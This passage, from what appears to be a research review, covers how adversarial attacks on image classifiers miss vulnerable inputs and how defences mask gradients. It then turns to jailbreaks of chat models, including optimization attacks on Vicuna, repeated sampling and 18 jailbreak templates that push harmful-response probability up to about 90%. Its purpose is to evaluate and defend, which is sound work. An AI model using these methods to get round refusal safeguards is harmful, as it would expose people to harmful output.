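A failed test shows that the attack is weak, but the defence may still be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which removes the reason to believe the theorem but doesn't show that it is false.

Unlike exact verification, the test can be used on large networks, but adapting it takes some work. A classifier without a linear readout needs a new readout of its own type, which may be impossible for some designs. All the experiments together took about 2,500 GPU hours.

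### Guaranteed solutions in text

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues faced the same problem with language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They tried to make Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output, produce toxic words. Two attacks that search for suitable text by optimization succeeded at most 8% of the time, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were poor.

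To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, because the construction needs a very large number of runs. They worked backwards from what the model could produce:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack".
2. Put many different sequences of tokens in front of it. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Try every possible sequence, or a million random ones if there are too many.
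3. Record what the model writes next in each case. After "Barack" it almost always writes "Obama", but if the text before it contains an opening bracket, the model may close the bracket instead.
4. Choose a very rare continuation as the target. An attack passes if it finds any sequence that makes the model write this continuation.

Brute force has already found one such sequence, so a solution exists. The targets were harmless, but that doesn't matter when testing how well an attack searches. Carlini and colleagues used eight sets of cases, varying the target's length and the number of tokens the attacker controlled (2 to 20). They also tried giving the attacks more tokens than a solution required.

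| Tokens the attack could use | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The number in the test case | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

In the basic test, the attacks therefore missed 89% and 97% of the solvable cases. Their low success rates on Vicuna were very weak evidence of robustness, because the rates would probably have been low even if harmful inputs existed. So Carlini and colleagues left open how robust such models truly are.

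The target continuations in these cases had a probability of about one in a million. If one sequence in a million works, three million random tries have about a 95% chance of finding one. But nobody knows whether inputs that produce harmful text are equally rare, so the miss rates for GPT-2 cannot be assumed to apply to Vicuna.

These percentages describe two attacks available in 2023 and are not estimates for current ones. *Position* (2025) still described automated searches over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and said the best attacks often come from human experts. A test with planted solutions can measure an algorithm's miss rate, but it can't easily do so for a person who invents a new approach. The test also needs a success condition that a computer can check, such as "the model writes this token", but *Position* points out that "harmful" has no formal definition.

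### Using the best of many attacks as the truth

The second method requires no change to the model. The tester runs several attacks, lists as vulnerable every input on which at least one succeeds, and calculates the share of that list that each attack misses.

Suppose an attack breaks 30 of 90 correctly classified inputs, and the pool of attacks it belongs to breaks 40. The attack missed 10 of the 40 inputs known to be vulnerable, a miss rate of 25%. Now suppose the whole pool missed another 20 vulnerable inputs. The attack's true miss rate is then 30 out of 60, or 50%.

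Each undiscovered vulnerable input adds one to the attack's misses and one to the number of vulnerable inputs, and adding one to both can't lower the fraction. The pool therefore gives a lower bound. If ρ_P is the robust accuracy that remains after the whole pool, then

m ≥ (ρ_A − ρ_P) / (c − ρ_P).

The miss rate also can't exceed the raw failure rate, ρ_A / c. In the example, it must lie between 25% and 67%.

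This range is narrowest for weak models, where the pooled attacks break almost every input. It widens as more inputs survive, because each survivor could be robust or could have an adversarial example that no attack found. For one of the CIFAR-10 models discussed below, AutoAttack and a newer set of attacks both gave a robust accuracy of 67.8%. From these two totals alone, AutoAttack's miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to at least 68%.

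The lower bound is valid only if every success in the pool is genuine. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because their attack could change images by more than the permitted radius. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. In a pool, one such attack would mark robust inputs as vulnerable and make every other attack's miss rate look too high. To catch such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and check them with a separate program.

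### A blind spot that four attacks shared

The pool's lower bound can be far below the true miss rate. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) showed this in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their attack relies on a ReLU network being linear within each of a huge number of regions. It looks for the nearest adversarial example within one region, moves to another region near the best example so far, and repeats, rather than climbing the gradient of the loss.

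They compared the new attack with PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 500 MNIST images. One model was trained to resist changes in the maximum norm, but the test measured changes by Euclidean distance. At a radius of 2.0, this model's robust accuracy was 53.6% under the best of the older attacks and 3.2% under the new one.

With these totals, we can see how the lower bounds on the older attacks' miss rates changed. The model's clean accuracy was 98.4%.

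| Attack | Robust accuracy | Lower bound from the older attacks | Lower bound after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 81.2% | 62% | 82% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 53.6% | 0% | 53% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% | 24% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 91.8% | 85% | 93% |

Before the new attack, PGD with 10,000 starts was the strongest, so these totals gave no sign that it had missed anything. It had in fact missed more than half of the vulnerable images. Its raw failure rate was 54.5%, so we now know its miss rate to within about two percentage points. (The calculation uses the lowest total from any one attack, which is safe but cautious. Combining the attacks image by image could only raise the bounds.)

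Using more attacks would not necessarily have solved the problem. Croce and colleagues note that other researchers had tested the same model at a radius of 1.5 with 11 attacks of various kinds, counting an image as broken if any attack succeeded. Together, the 11 attacks left 35% of images unbroken, while the new attack alone left 25.8%.

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack came slightly closer to the lowest result on average than the new attack did. But in the main comparison, the new attack was never more than 5 points above the lowest result, while every older attack was at least 50.4 points above it in some test. The new attack took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on a single graphics processor, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

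We might be able to estimate how many vulnerable inputs the attacks missed from how much their successes overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by trapping twice. Suppose attack A breaks 300 inputs and attack B breaks 240, with 200 in common. B found two thirds of the inputs that A found. If the two attacks miss inputs independently, B's 240 are also about two thirds of all vulnerable inputs, so the total is about 360. Together the attacks broke 340, which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

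Attacks are rarely independent, because an input that is hard for one attack is often hard for a similar one. If A and B broke exactly the same inputs, the estimate would be that none remained, even if both had missed hundreds. Agreement between attacks is strong evidence that few were missed only if the attacks search differently enough to have different weaknesses.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

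*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) applies the pooling method on a much larger scale. It tests 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Each attack can make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. For every image, the benchmark records the shortest distance at which any attack in the same norm succeeded, and uses these distances to draw the pool's curve of robust accuracy against radius.

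Their optimality score compares an attack's curve with the pool's. Let ε₀ be the radius at which the pool has broken every image, T_A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and T_P the area under the pool's curve. The score is then

(c · ε₀ − T_A) / (c · ε₀ − T_P).

An attack scores 1 if it matches the pool on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over models to rank the attacks.

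No attack averaged 100%, so even the best ones missed closer adversarial examples that other attacks found. The best attack in the maximum norm on CIFAR-10 was a version of Auto-PGD that aims at particular wrong labels, which scored 97.6%. The best scores for the other distance measures were 98.4% for the number of changed values, 93.2% for the sum of the changes and 92.9% for Euclidean distance.

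Subtracting the score from 1 does not give the attack's miss rate. Suppose c is 90%, ε₀ is 10 brightness steps, and the areas are 3.6 for the attack and 3 for the pool. The score is then (9 − 3.6) / (9 − 3), or 90%. The areas are average distances, with misclassified images counted as zero, so the attack's average distance is 20% longer than the pool's. How many adversarial examples the attack misses at a given radius depends on how many images have distances close to that radius.

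The score is also sensitive to the most robust image. If one image in 10,000 raised ε₀ from 10 steps to 20, the areas would barely change, but the score would rise from 90% to 96%. A score near 100% can therefore look more reassuring than the distances justify.

AttackBench also shows that an attack's miss rate depends on its implementation and its budget. For changes measured by their sum, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced much of the gap to the number of random starts, which was one in the original and five in the library. The extra starts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller radii. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary of the project by some of the same researchers, advises testers to check an implementation before relying on it.

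### Choosing a smaller pool

Running a hundred attacks on every new model is impractical. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues look for smaller combinations of attacks that perform nearly as well as a full pool. Their pool has seven basic attacks, which they also run from several random starts and towards different wrong labels. They take the pool's best result for each image and call the resulting curve the "attack frontier".

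An algorithm builds the combination in steps, each time giving more queries (passes through the model) to whichever attack would raise the average optimality score most per additional query. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model.

The largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 10 of the 13 test models in the maximum norm, 12 in Euclidean distance and all 13 in the sum of the changes. Its average score in the maximum norm was 99.57%, only slightly above the 99.29% average at 4,000 queries, a third of the budget.

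Those scores cover the whole curve. At the standard radius in the maximum norm, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, although the difference was never more than 0.9 points. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 32.2% and the combination reduced it to 33.1%. The combination must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 0.9% of the images, despite an optimality score of 99.37%.

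AutoAttack missed more adversarial examples when the changes to images were measured by Euclidean distance. On another ImageNet model, it left 20.3% robust accuracy and the largest combination of attacks left 15.5%, so AutoAttack's figure was at least 4.8 points too high. It therefore missed at least 5.7% of the vulnerable images. This lower bound assumes that the model classified every unchanged image correctly, and it rises if clean accuracy was lower.

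Scionis and colleagues also suggest using the smallest combination to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, more queries to the new one can't reverse the order. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it, so the early rejection, though sound relative to the pool, may be wrong about absolute robustness.

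Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that make gradients uninformative, because every attack in it uses gradients. All the attacks might fail on such a model and give very similar results, so they would get high optimality scores against a frontier that is far from the truth. Scionis and colleagues propose adding attacks that do not use gradients.

### Are planted examples as hard to find as natural ones?

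Planting adversarial examples avoids shared blind spots, because the tester knows that a solution exists even if every attack misses it. But it measures the miss rate on artificial examples, and natural ones may be easier or harder to find. When a later attack has found adversarial examples for almost all of a model's inputs, we can compare an earlier attack's miss rates on planted and natural examples.

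In one such case, the planted examples were easier to find than the real ones. "Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, using noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Zhang and colleagues applied the binarization test to its original evaluation, which missed 40% of the planted examples. On CIFAR-10, the model's clean accuracy was 88.9%. Its robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under the best later attacks combined.

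From these figures, AutoAttack's miss rate on natural examples was between 65% and 70%. The sampling margin is about 10 points, because the figures come from only 100 images and the defence's answers are partly random, but the miss rate is still well above the 40% for planted examples. If a tester had used the planted miss rate in the correction formula, the estimate of absolute robust accuracy would have been 88.9 − (88.9 − 61.8) / 0.6, or about 44%. The later attacks showed that the true figure was no higher than about 11%.

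Sarkar and colleagues' defence seems to be a case in the other direction, where the attack missed a larger share of the planted examples than of the natural ones. The original attack missed 96% of the planted examples. On natural images it left 60.15% robust accuracy, so its miss rate there was at most 60.15% divided by the clean accuracy. That limit is below 96% if the clean accuracy was at least 63%, and using 96% in the correction formula would then give a negative robust accuracy, which is impossible.

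Zimmermann and colleagues also found four stronger attacks that had broken the defences but still failed the binarization test. These attacks may also have missed some natural examples, but they found enough to refute the original claims.

The planted example lies in a random direction from the image, while natural adversarial examples lie wherever training left the model weak. The new readout also has only two classes and replaces the original last layer, so the test may remove something that made the original model hard to attack. Zimmermann and colleagues try to limit this problem by giving the new readout's scores a range similar to that of the original scores.

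The planted miss rate also depends on how hard the tester makes the test. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the difficulty for a defence on which three attacks had left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted point, the two weaker attacks and random search found fewer planted examples, while the strongest attack still found all of them. The test separated the strongest attack from the weaker ones, but it gave no single miss rate for either weaker attack that a tester could use to correct the robust accuracy measured with that attack.

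## Why do attacks miss adversarial examples, and can the cause be detected?

An attack can miss adversarial examples because they occupy only a tiny part of the perturbation set. It can also miss common ones if a fault in the attack or a feature of the model keeps the search from reaching them. In one case below, repairing the attack lowered a model's measured robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

Many of the reasons attacks miss adversarial examples involve the gradient that PGD follows. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients stop or mislead an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking can make gradient-based attacks fail without reducing the number of adversarial examples.

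### Gradients that round to zero

Take a model with two classes and a single brightness value, x, which is 0.50 in the original and which the attacker may change by up to 0.03. Suppose the right class leads the wrong one by a score of

6,000 · (x − 0.48).

The lead is 120 at the original and negative below 0.48, so every value from 0.47 up to 0.48 is an adversarial example.

To compute the loss, the model first turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. At x = 0.50 the wrong class gets a probability of about e^−120, or 8 × 10^−53, and the slope of the loss is about −5 × 10^−49. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10^−45, so the computer rounds the slope to 0. PGD moves in the direction given by the sign of the slope, and the sign of 0 is 0, so if it starts from the original input, it stays there however many iterations it runs.

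Dividing both scores by 100 leaves every label and every adversarial example unchanged, but the lead at 0.50 becomes 1.2 and the slope becomes about −14. As a result, PGD with a step size of 0.01 reaches 0.47 in three steps and succeeds. Conversely, a developer could make an ordinary model look robust to this attack by multiplying its scores by 100.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. At PGD's first step, the gradient was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles on a small convolutional network, and for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles on a residual network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* attributes the zeros to 32-bit arithmetic.

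Rounding can also make a gradient inaccurate without making it zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show how the error depends on the gap between the two highest scores. They rescale the scores at every step to keep this gap at a fixed, well-chosen size. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this worked better than four older loss functions.

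### Steps without a useful derivative

Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A larger change does alter the output. JPEG compression, which also involves rounding, causes the same problem.

The standard remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real rounding step to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This often works because such steps change the image only slightly.

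Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. A gradient reflects only the ReLU units that are on at the current image, and a large step can switch others on. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that a single full-size step at 8/255 switched about 8% of the ReLU units in a small CIFAR-10 network and changed the outcome in 21% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. They propose using smooth substitutes for both when computing the gradient.

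Incorrect gradients still affect evaluations of newer defences. Talluri cites work on defences that clean each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. Evaluations of these defences had computed the gradients through these steps incorrectly, and a tool called DiffBreak now computes them correctly.

### How much three corrections change

Lee and Chandrakasan measured the effect of three faults on networks that nobody had designed to mask gradients. The first two are losses close to zero and the switching of units. To correct for a loss close to zero, they aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which gives a larger loss and a usable gradient. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for three of their networks. (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

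| Network and attack | No correction | Near-zero loss corrected | Switching corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network, one step | 28.7% | 9.9% | 26.9% | 6.9% |
| Small CIFAR-10 network, PGD | 6.3% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Wide SVHN network, one step | 49.7% | 45.5% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Wide SVHN network, PGD | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Wide TinyImageNet network, PGD | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

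The corrections matter most for the one-step attack. PGD takes smaller steps, which switch fewer units, and it recomputes the gradient after each one.

The third fault is stopping the attack too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an unusually strong penalty on large parameters. After five PGD steps, its robust accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's robust accuracy was below 0.1%, so the penalty had only made the attack slower. With the same number of gradient computations as five ordinary steps, starting PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly lowered the 7.11% to 4.82% or 3.60%, depending on how they estimated the direction.

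These faults can distort comparisons between models even more than individual scores. In one test, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 points more robust, but correcting for near-zero loss and switching reduced its advantage to 0.41 points. Adversarially trained networks were much less affected. In a comparison of training methods, the adversarially trained network's score under PGD fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

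The corrections removed only about a third of PGD's overestimate on an MNIST network whose exact robust accuracy was known. At ε = 0.4, the exact robust accuracy was 52.40%, while PGD gave 54.96% without the corrections and 54.09% with them.

### Randomness in the defence

A defence may rotate, shift or blur each image at random before classifying it. The attack then computes its gradient for one random choice, but the model classifies the altered image using another. A step that would have fooled the model under the first choice may not fool it under the second.

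When a model's randomness makes the gradient noisy, an attack can average the gradient over many random choices at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Averaging over 100 independent choices reduces the noise by a factor of ten, which may be enough to reveal a direction that usually works. Averaging also helps when a model has no randomness but its loss jumps up and down between neighbouring images. In that case, the attack averages the gradient over random points near the current image.

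Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple way to test whether randomness is what stops an attack. The tester holds the defence's random choices constant and reruns the attack. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly. If it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and measure how the success rate changes.

### A loss that does not track mistakes

Even a perfect search can fail if it maximizes the wrong quantity. An attacker wants the model to make a mistake, but the model's answer is either right or wrong, with nothing in between, so there is no useful gradient to follow. PGD therefore maximizes the loss as a smooth substitute.

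Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitute suits the defender but not the attacker. Losses used in training are upper bounds on the error, so a defender who lowers the loss also limits the error. An attacker who raises the loss has no such guarantee, because the loss can rise while the error stays at zero.

Their example works with ten classes. Suppose the attacker can reach only two images:

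- On image A, the correct class has a probability of 11%, one wrong class has 9% and the other eight have 10% each. The model is right, and its loss is −ln 0.11, or 2.21.
- On image B, the correct class has 49% and one wrong class has 51%. The model is wrong, but its loss is only −ln 0.49, or 0.71.

An attack that maximizes the loss fails when it chooses a correctly classified input A over an adversarial example B because A has the higher loss. This cannot happen with only two classes, because the loss then rises whenever the wrong class gains on the correct one.

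Robey and colleagues propose an attack called BETA, which maximizes the margin

M_j = (score of wrong class j) − (score of the correct class).

BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin. If that margin is positive, the image is an adversarial example. There is provably no adversarial example if the largest possible margin is zero or less. But a gradient search may stop at a local peak below the true maximum, so a failed run of BETA does not certify that no adversarial example exists.

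On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps and a single start gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's. The targeted version of Auto-PGD did at least as well with the same number of steps, so the results support comparing class scores in general more than they support BETA itself.

How much the usual loss weakens attacks in practice is less clear. On a PGD-trained model, 40 steps of PGD left 45.91% robust accuracy and ten steps of BETA left 43.64%. However, BETA ran those ten steps for each of nine wrong classes, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation.

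### An attack on only part of the defence

An attack can also fail because it treats a defence as an ordinary classifier. In a 2026 case, the defence gives each real class a "dummy" partner and trains the network to put adversarial examples there. If an attacked picture of a horse lands in "dummy horse", the defence correctly answers "horse".

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains why AutoAttack does badly here. AutoAttack's objective is to push the score of "horse" below the highest other score, and the easiest way to do that is usually to raise "dummy horse". This meets the objective but doesn't change the final answer. The attack succeeds only if some other class, such as "truck", scores higher than both "horse" and "dummy horse".

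DAWA lowers both scores at once and gives more weight to the higher one. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under DAWA. Since clean accuracy was 88.81%, AutoAttack must have missed at least 49% of the vulnerable images. Across six models, robust accuracy was between 10 and 29 points higher under AutoAttack than under DAWA. DAWA used at most 1,000 steps and AutoAttack 4,900, so more steps with the old objective would probably not have closed the gap.

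Privacy research has a similar problem with attacks that try to reconstruct a model's training images. Some defences change the gradients that these attacks follow, but researchers kept testing these defences with fixed attacks and settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that the resulting privacy can be an artefact of the test.

### Six indicators of attack failure

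Testers can look for many of these faults automatically. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six indicators, each with its own remedy:

| Indicator | What the tester measures | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the original image | It is zero, or the software returns an error | Use BPDA, or skip the softmax |
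| Unstable predictions | The average relative change in the loss at 100 random points very close to the image | A change of 10% or more | Average the gradient over random draws |
| Silent success | Every image on the attack's path | An earlier image was adversarial, but the last one is not | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimization | The share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last ten iterations | A share of 1% or more | Use more iterations or larger steps |
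| Transfer failure | The result on both the real model and the simpler one that the attack used in its place | The image fools only the simpler model | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The result of the same attack with no limit on ε | It still fails | Change the loss |

The measure for unstable predictions compares the loss at the image, L_0, with the losses at the 100 random points, L_1 to L_100. It is the average of |L_0 − L_i| / L_0, capped at 1. In the study, it was above 0.4 for the two models with noisy losses and close to 0 for the rest, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

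To detect incomplete optimization, the tester records the best loss so far after each iteration. If the best loss improved by 2.0 in total and 0.1 of that came in the last ten iterations, those iterations account for 5% of the improvement, and the attack was still making progress when it stopped.

Silent success was a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image on the attack's path even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

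Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the first two indicators on a few images before running the full attack, because attacking thousands of images is pointless if the gradients are useless. The tester then runs the attack and checks the next three. If none of them triggers but the attack still fails, the tester runs it without a limit on ε. Most remedies are routine, but writing a new loss or building an attack on the full defence still takes human judgement.

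### Seven defences before and after repair

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They first repeated the original evaluation, then used the indicators to repair the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Indicators triggered at first | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Trains the network to give extreme scores | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
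| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Transforms each image at random | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
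| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects images around which the model's answers behave unusually | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses each image first | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% to 85%, depending on the attack | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Adds a class for suspicious images | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

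The original attack on the ensemble used too few steps. It took ten steps of 0.003, while ε was 0.031, so if it started from the original image, it could not quite reach the edge of the perturbation set even when every step went in the same direction. Using 100 steps broke the defence on every image.

Results from Auto-PGD's two losses show why a tester should not rely on either one alone. Against defensive distillation, the usual loss left 99% robust accuracy, while the loss based on score differences left 0%. Against "Turning a weakness into a strength", the usual loss left 3% and the score-difference loss left 68%.

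This test favoured the indicators, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose evaluations they knew were wrong. But they also included two sound evaluations, of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered on either. Nobody had previously broken deep neural rejection, so the indicators helped expose at least one new failure.

### Cheap sanity checks

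Carlini and colleagues list simpler checks that need no special software. Most of them compare two attacks when one should be at least as strong as the other:

| What should happen | Likely fault if it does not |
|---|---|
| Success rises as ε grows | The search is missing adversarial examples at larger radii |
| Success reaches 100% when changes are unlimited | The tester has applied the attack incorrectly |
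| Many steps work better than one | The step size is wrong, or the iterative attack has a bug |
| Attacks that use gradients beat those that do not | The model masks its gradients |
| Direct attacks beat examples made on a similar model | The model masks its gradients |
| Doubling the iterations adds no successes | The attack stopped too early |
| Random search finds nothing new | The main attack is missing easy examples |
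| The attack works once the tester removes the defence | Another part of the model is blocking the attack |

The tester should make these comparisons input by input, not on overall success rates. RobustBench has automated one of the checks by flagging a model if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, yields a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's other three attacks.

In Robey and colleagues' results, a model trained on the one-step attack finished training with 94.22% accuracy under that attack and 1.49% under ten steps of PGD. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 75.43%, so the one-step attack had made many images easier to classify. ρ_A cannot exceed clean accuracy, so it could not be 94% here.

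Carlini and colleagues recommend running the random search with a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. They say attacks with full access to the model generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they cite a case that required a million.

Developers of new defences still use checks of this kind. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the change in the loss after a small move in each of ten random directions. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor enormous, which *DRIFT* presents as evidence against gradient masking. Both measurements are necessary. In the ballot classifiers, the computed gradient was zero and the loss may have been too flat for a small move to change it, so the first comparison alone could have shown perfect agreement.

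*Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences based on image compression, checks for gradient masking by running attacks at larger values of ε. It argues that masking does not depend on ε, so if attacks succeed at a large ε, robustness at a smaller one is more likely to be genuine. This evidence is reasonable but inconclusive, because a larger ε also gives random starts more room to land outside a region with useless gradients.

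### Alarms and silence

If a check fails, something is wrong with the search, but the tester doesn't know how many adversarial examples the search missed. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models with no limit on ε, and it failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried, depending on the model. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable, which is fair because adversarial examples must exist when any change is allowed. But robust accuracy at 8/255 could be slightly or much too high, and the tester would need a better attack or a verifier to find out which.

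If every check passes, the tester has ruled out only the faults that the checks can detect. In the ten-class example, an attack that settles on image A can converge fully with a good gradient and a smooth loss, so none of the first five indicators would flag the problem. The unconstrained failure indicator might not flag it either, because the attack could succeed once it was free to make larger changes. Comparing attacks with and without gradients can also miss faults because, as Carlini and colleagues note, random defences often defeat existing attacks of both types.

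Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, trained three types of network at ten sizes each and found that larger networks withstood PGD better. They conclude that this result is reliable because none of the six indicators triggered and AutoAttack gave the same trend. These checks make the best-known causes of attack failure less likely, including the near-zero losses that had made Lee and Chandrakasan's wide networks look more robust than they were. However, the checks cannot exclude an unknown fault that grows with network size.

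Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and say that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item. In a 2026 review, Talluri writes that gradient masking is still an open problem, partly because no single procedure covers fixed models, random ones, models that combine several kinds of input, and AI agents.

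## Do the two notions carry over to language models?

Absolute and empirical robustness both carry over to language models, but their definitions must also specify which prompts count, how often a model with random outputs may fail, and who decides what counts as a failure. The last choice also undermines the rule that an attack can overestimate a model's robustness but never underestimate it.

For language models, the target is usually a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeds if it gets the model to comply with such a request. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the counterpart of empirical robust accuracy.

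### Which prompts the attacker may send

For an image x, the perturbation set S(x) is usually a small ball around x. For a harmful request x, it contains every prompt that the attacker may send to get x answered. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers almost always leave this set unbounded, because any input might lead to a harmful answer. But some inputs should hardly count as attacks, such as a prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, since the reply reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues find no general standard for excluding such cases.

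In a conversation, the attacker can choose each message after reading the previous reply, so the members of S(x) are strategies for choosing messages. The threat model must limit how many turns and fresh attempts the attacker gets. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) caps the number of strategies and the number of turns for each, then defines success as the probability of a jailbreak (a successful attack) within those limits.

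The attack success rate also depends on whether the model remembers earlier attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this on three tasks without changing the attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 trials when the model started each attempt afresh, and in 17 of 54 when it remembered the previous ones.

An unbounded set of allowed changes also removes the sanity check of rerunning a failed attack without a limit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check does not transfer directly to chat models, because attacks on them already have no limit on the prompt and still often fail without considerable manual effort.

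### Robustness with a threshold

A chat model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Write h(x′) for the probability that the model responds harmfully to the prompt x′, and τ for the highest probability that we are willing to accept. Absolute robustness becomes

R_τ(x) = 1 if h(x′) ≤ τ for every x′ in S(x), and R_τ(x) = 0 otherwise.

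The model therefore fails at x if at least one permitted prompt produces a harmful output with probability above τ. Unlike in probabilistic robustness, the attacker still picks the worst prompt, and τ only allows for the model's own randomness.

Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, so h(x′) is either 0 or 1 and the original definition applies. If the model samples from its full distribution, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every harmful text that fits within the length limit. No such model is robust at any request when τ = 0, so a useful threshold must be above 0.

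How high depends on how people use the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response would produce about one a day if it received a million requests a day. An attacker may also send the same prompt repeatedly. The chance of at least one harmful response in N independent attempts is

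1 − (1 − h)^N.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. To keep the risk over 392 attempts below 5%, τ for a single response would have to be below about 0.013%.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated harmful probabilities for models that all refused 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. Their method builds a tree of the model's most probable continuations, has a judge label each finished branch, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They then took the highest value over 18 known jailbreak templates, which gives an empirical counterpart of the worst case over S(x). The results for three of the models were:

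| Model | Harmful probability, unmodified request | Highest harmful probability with 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 78.2% |
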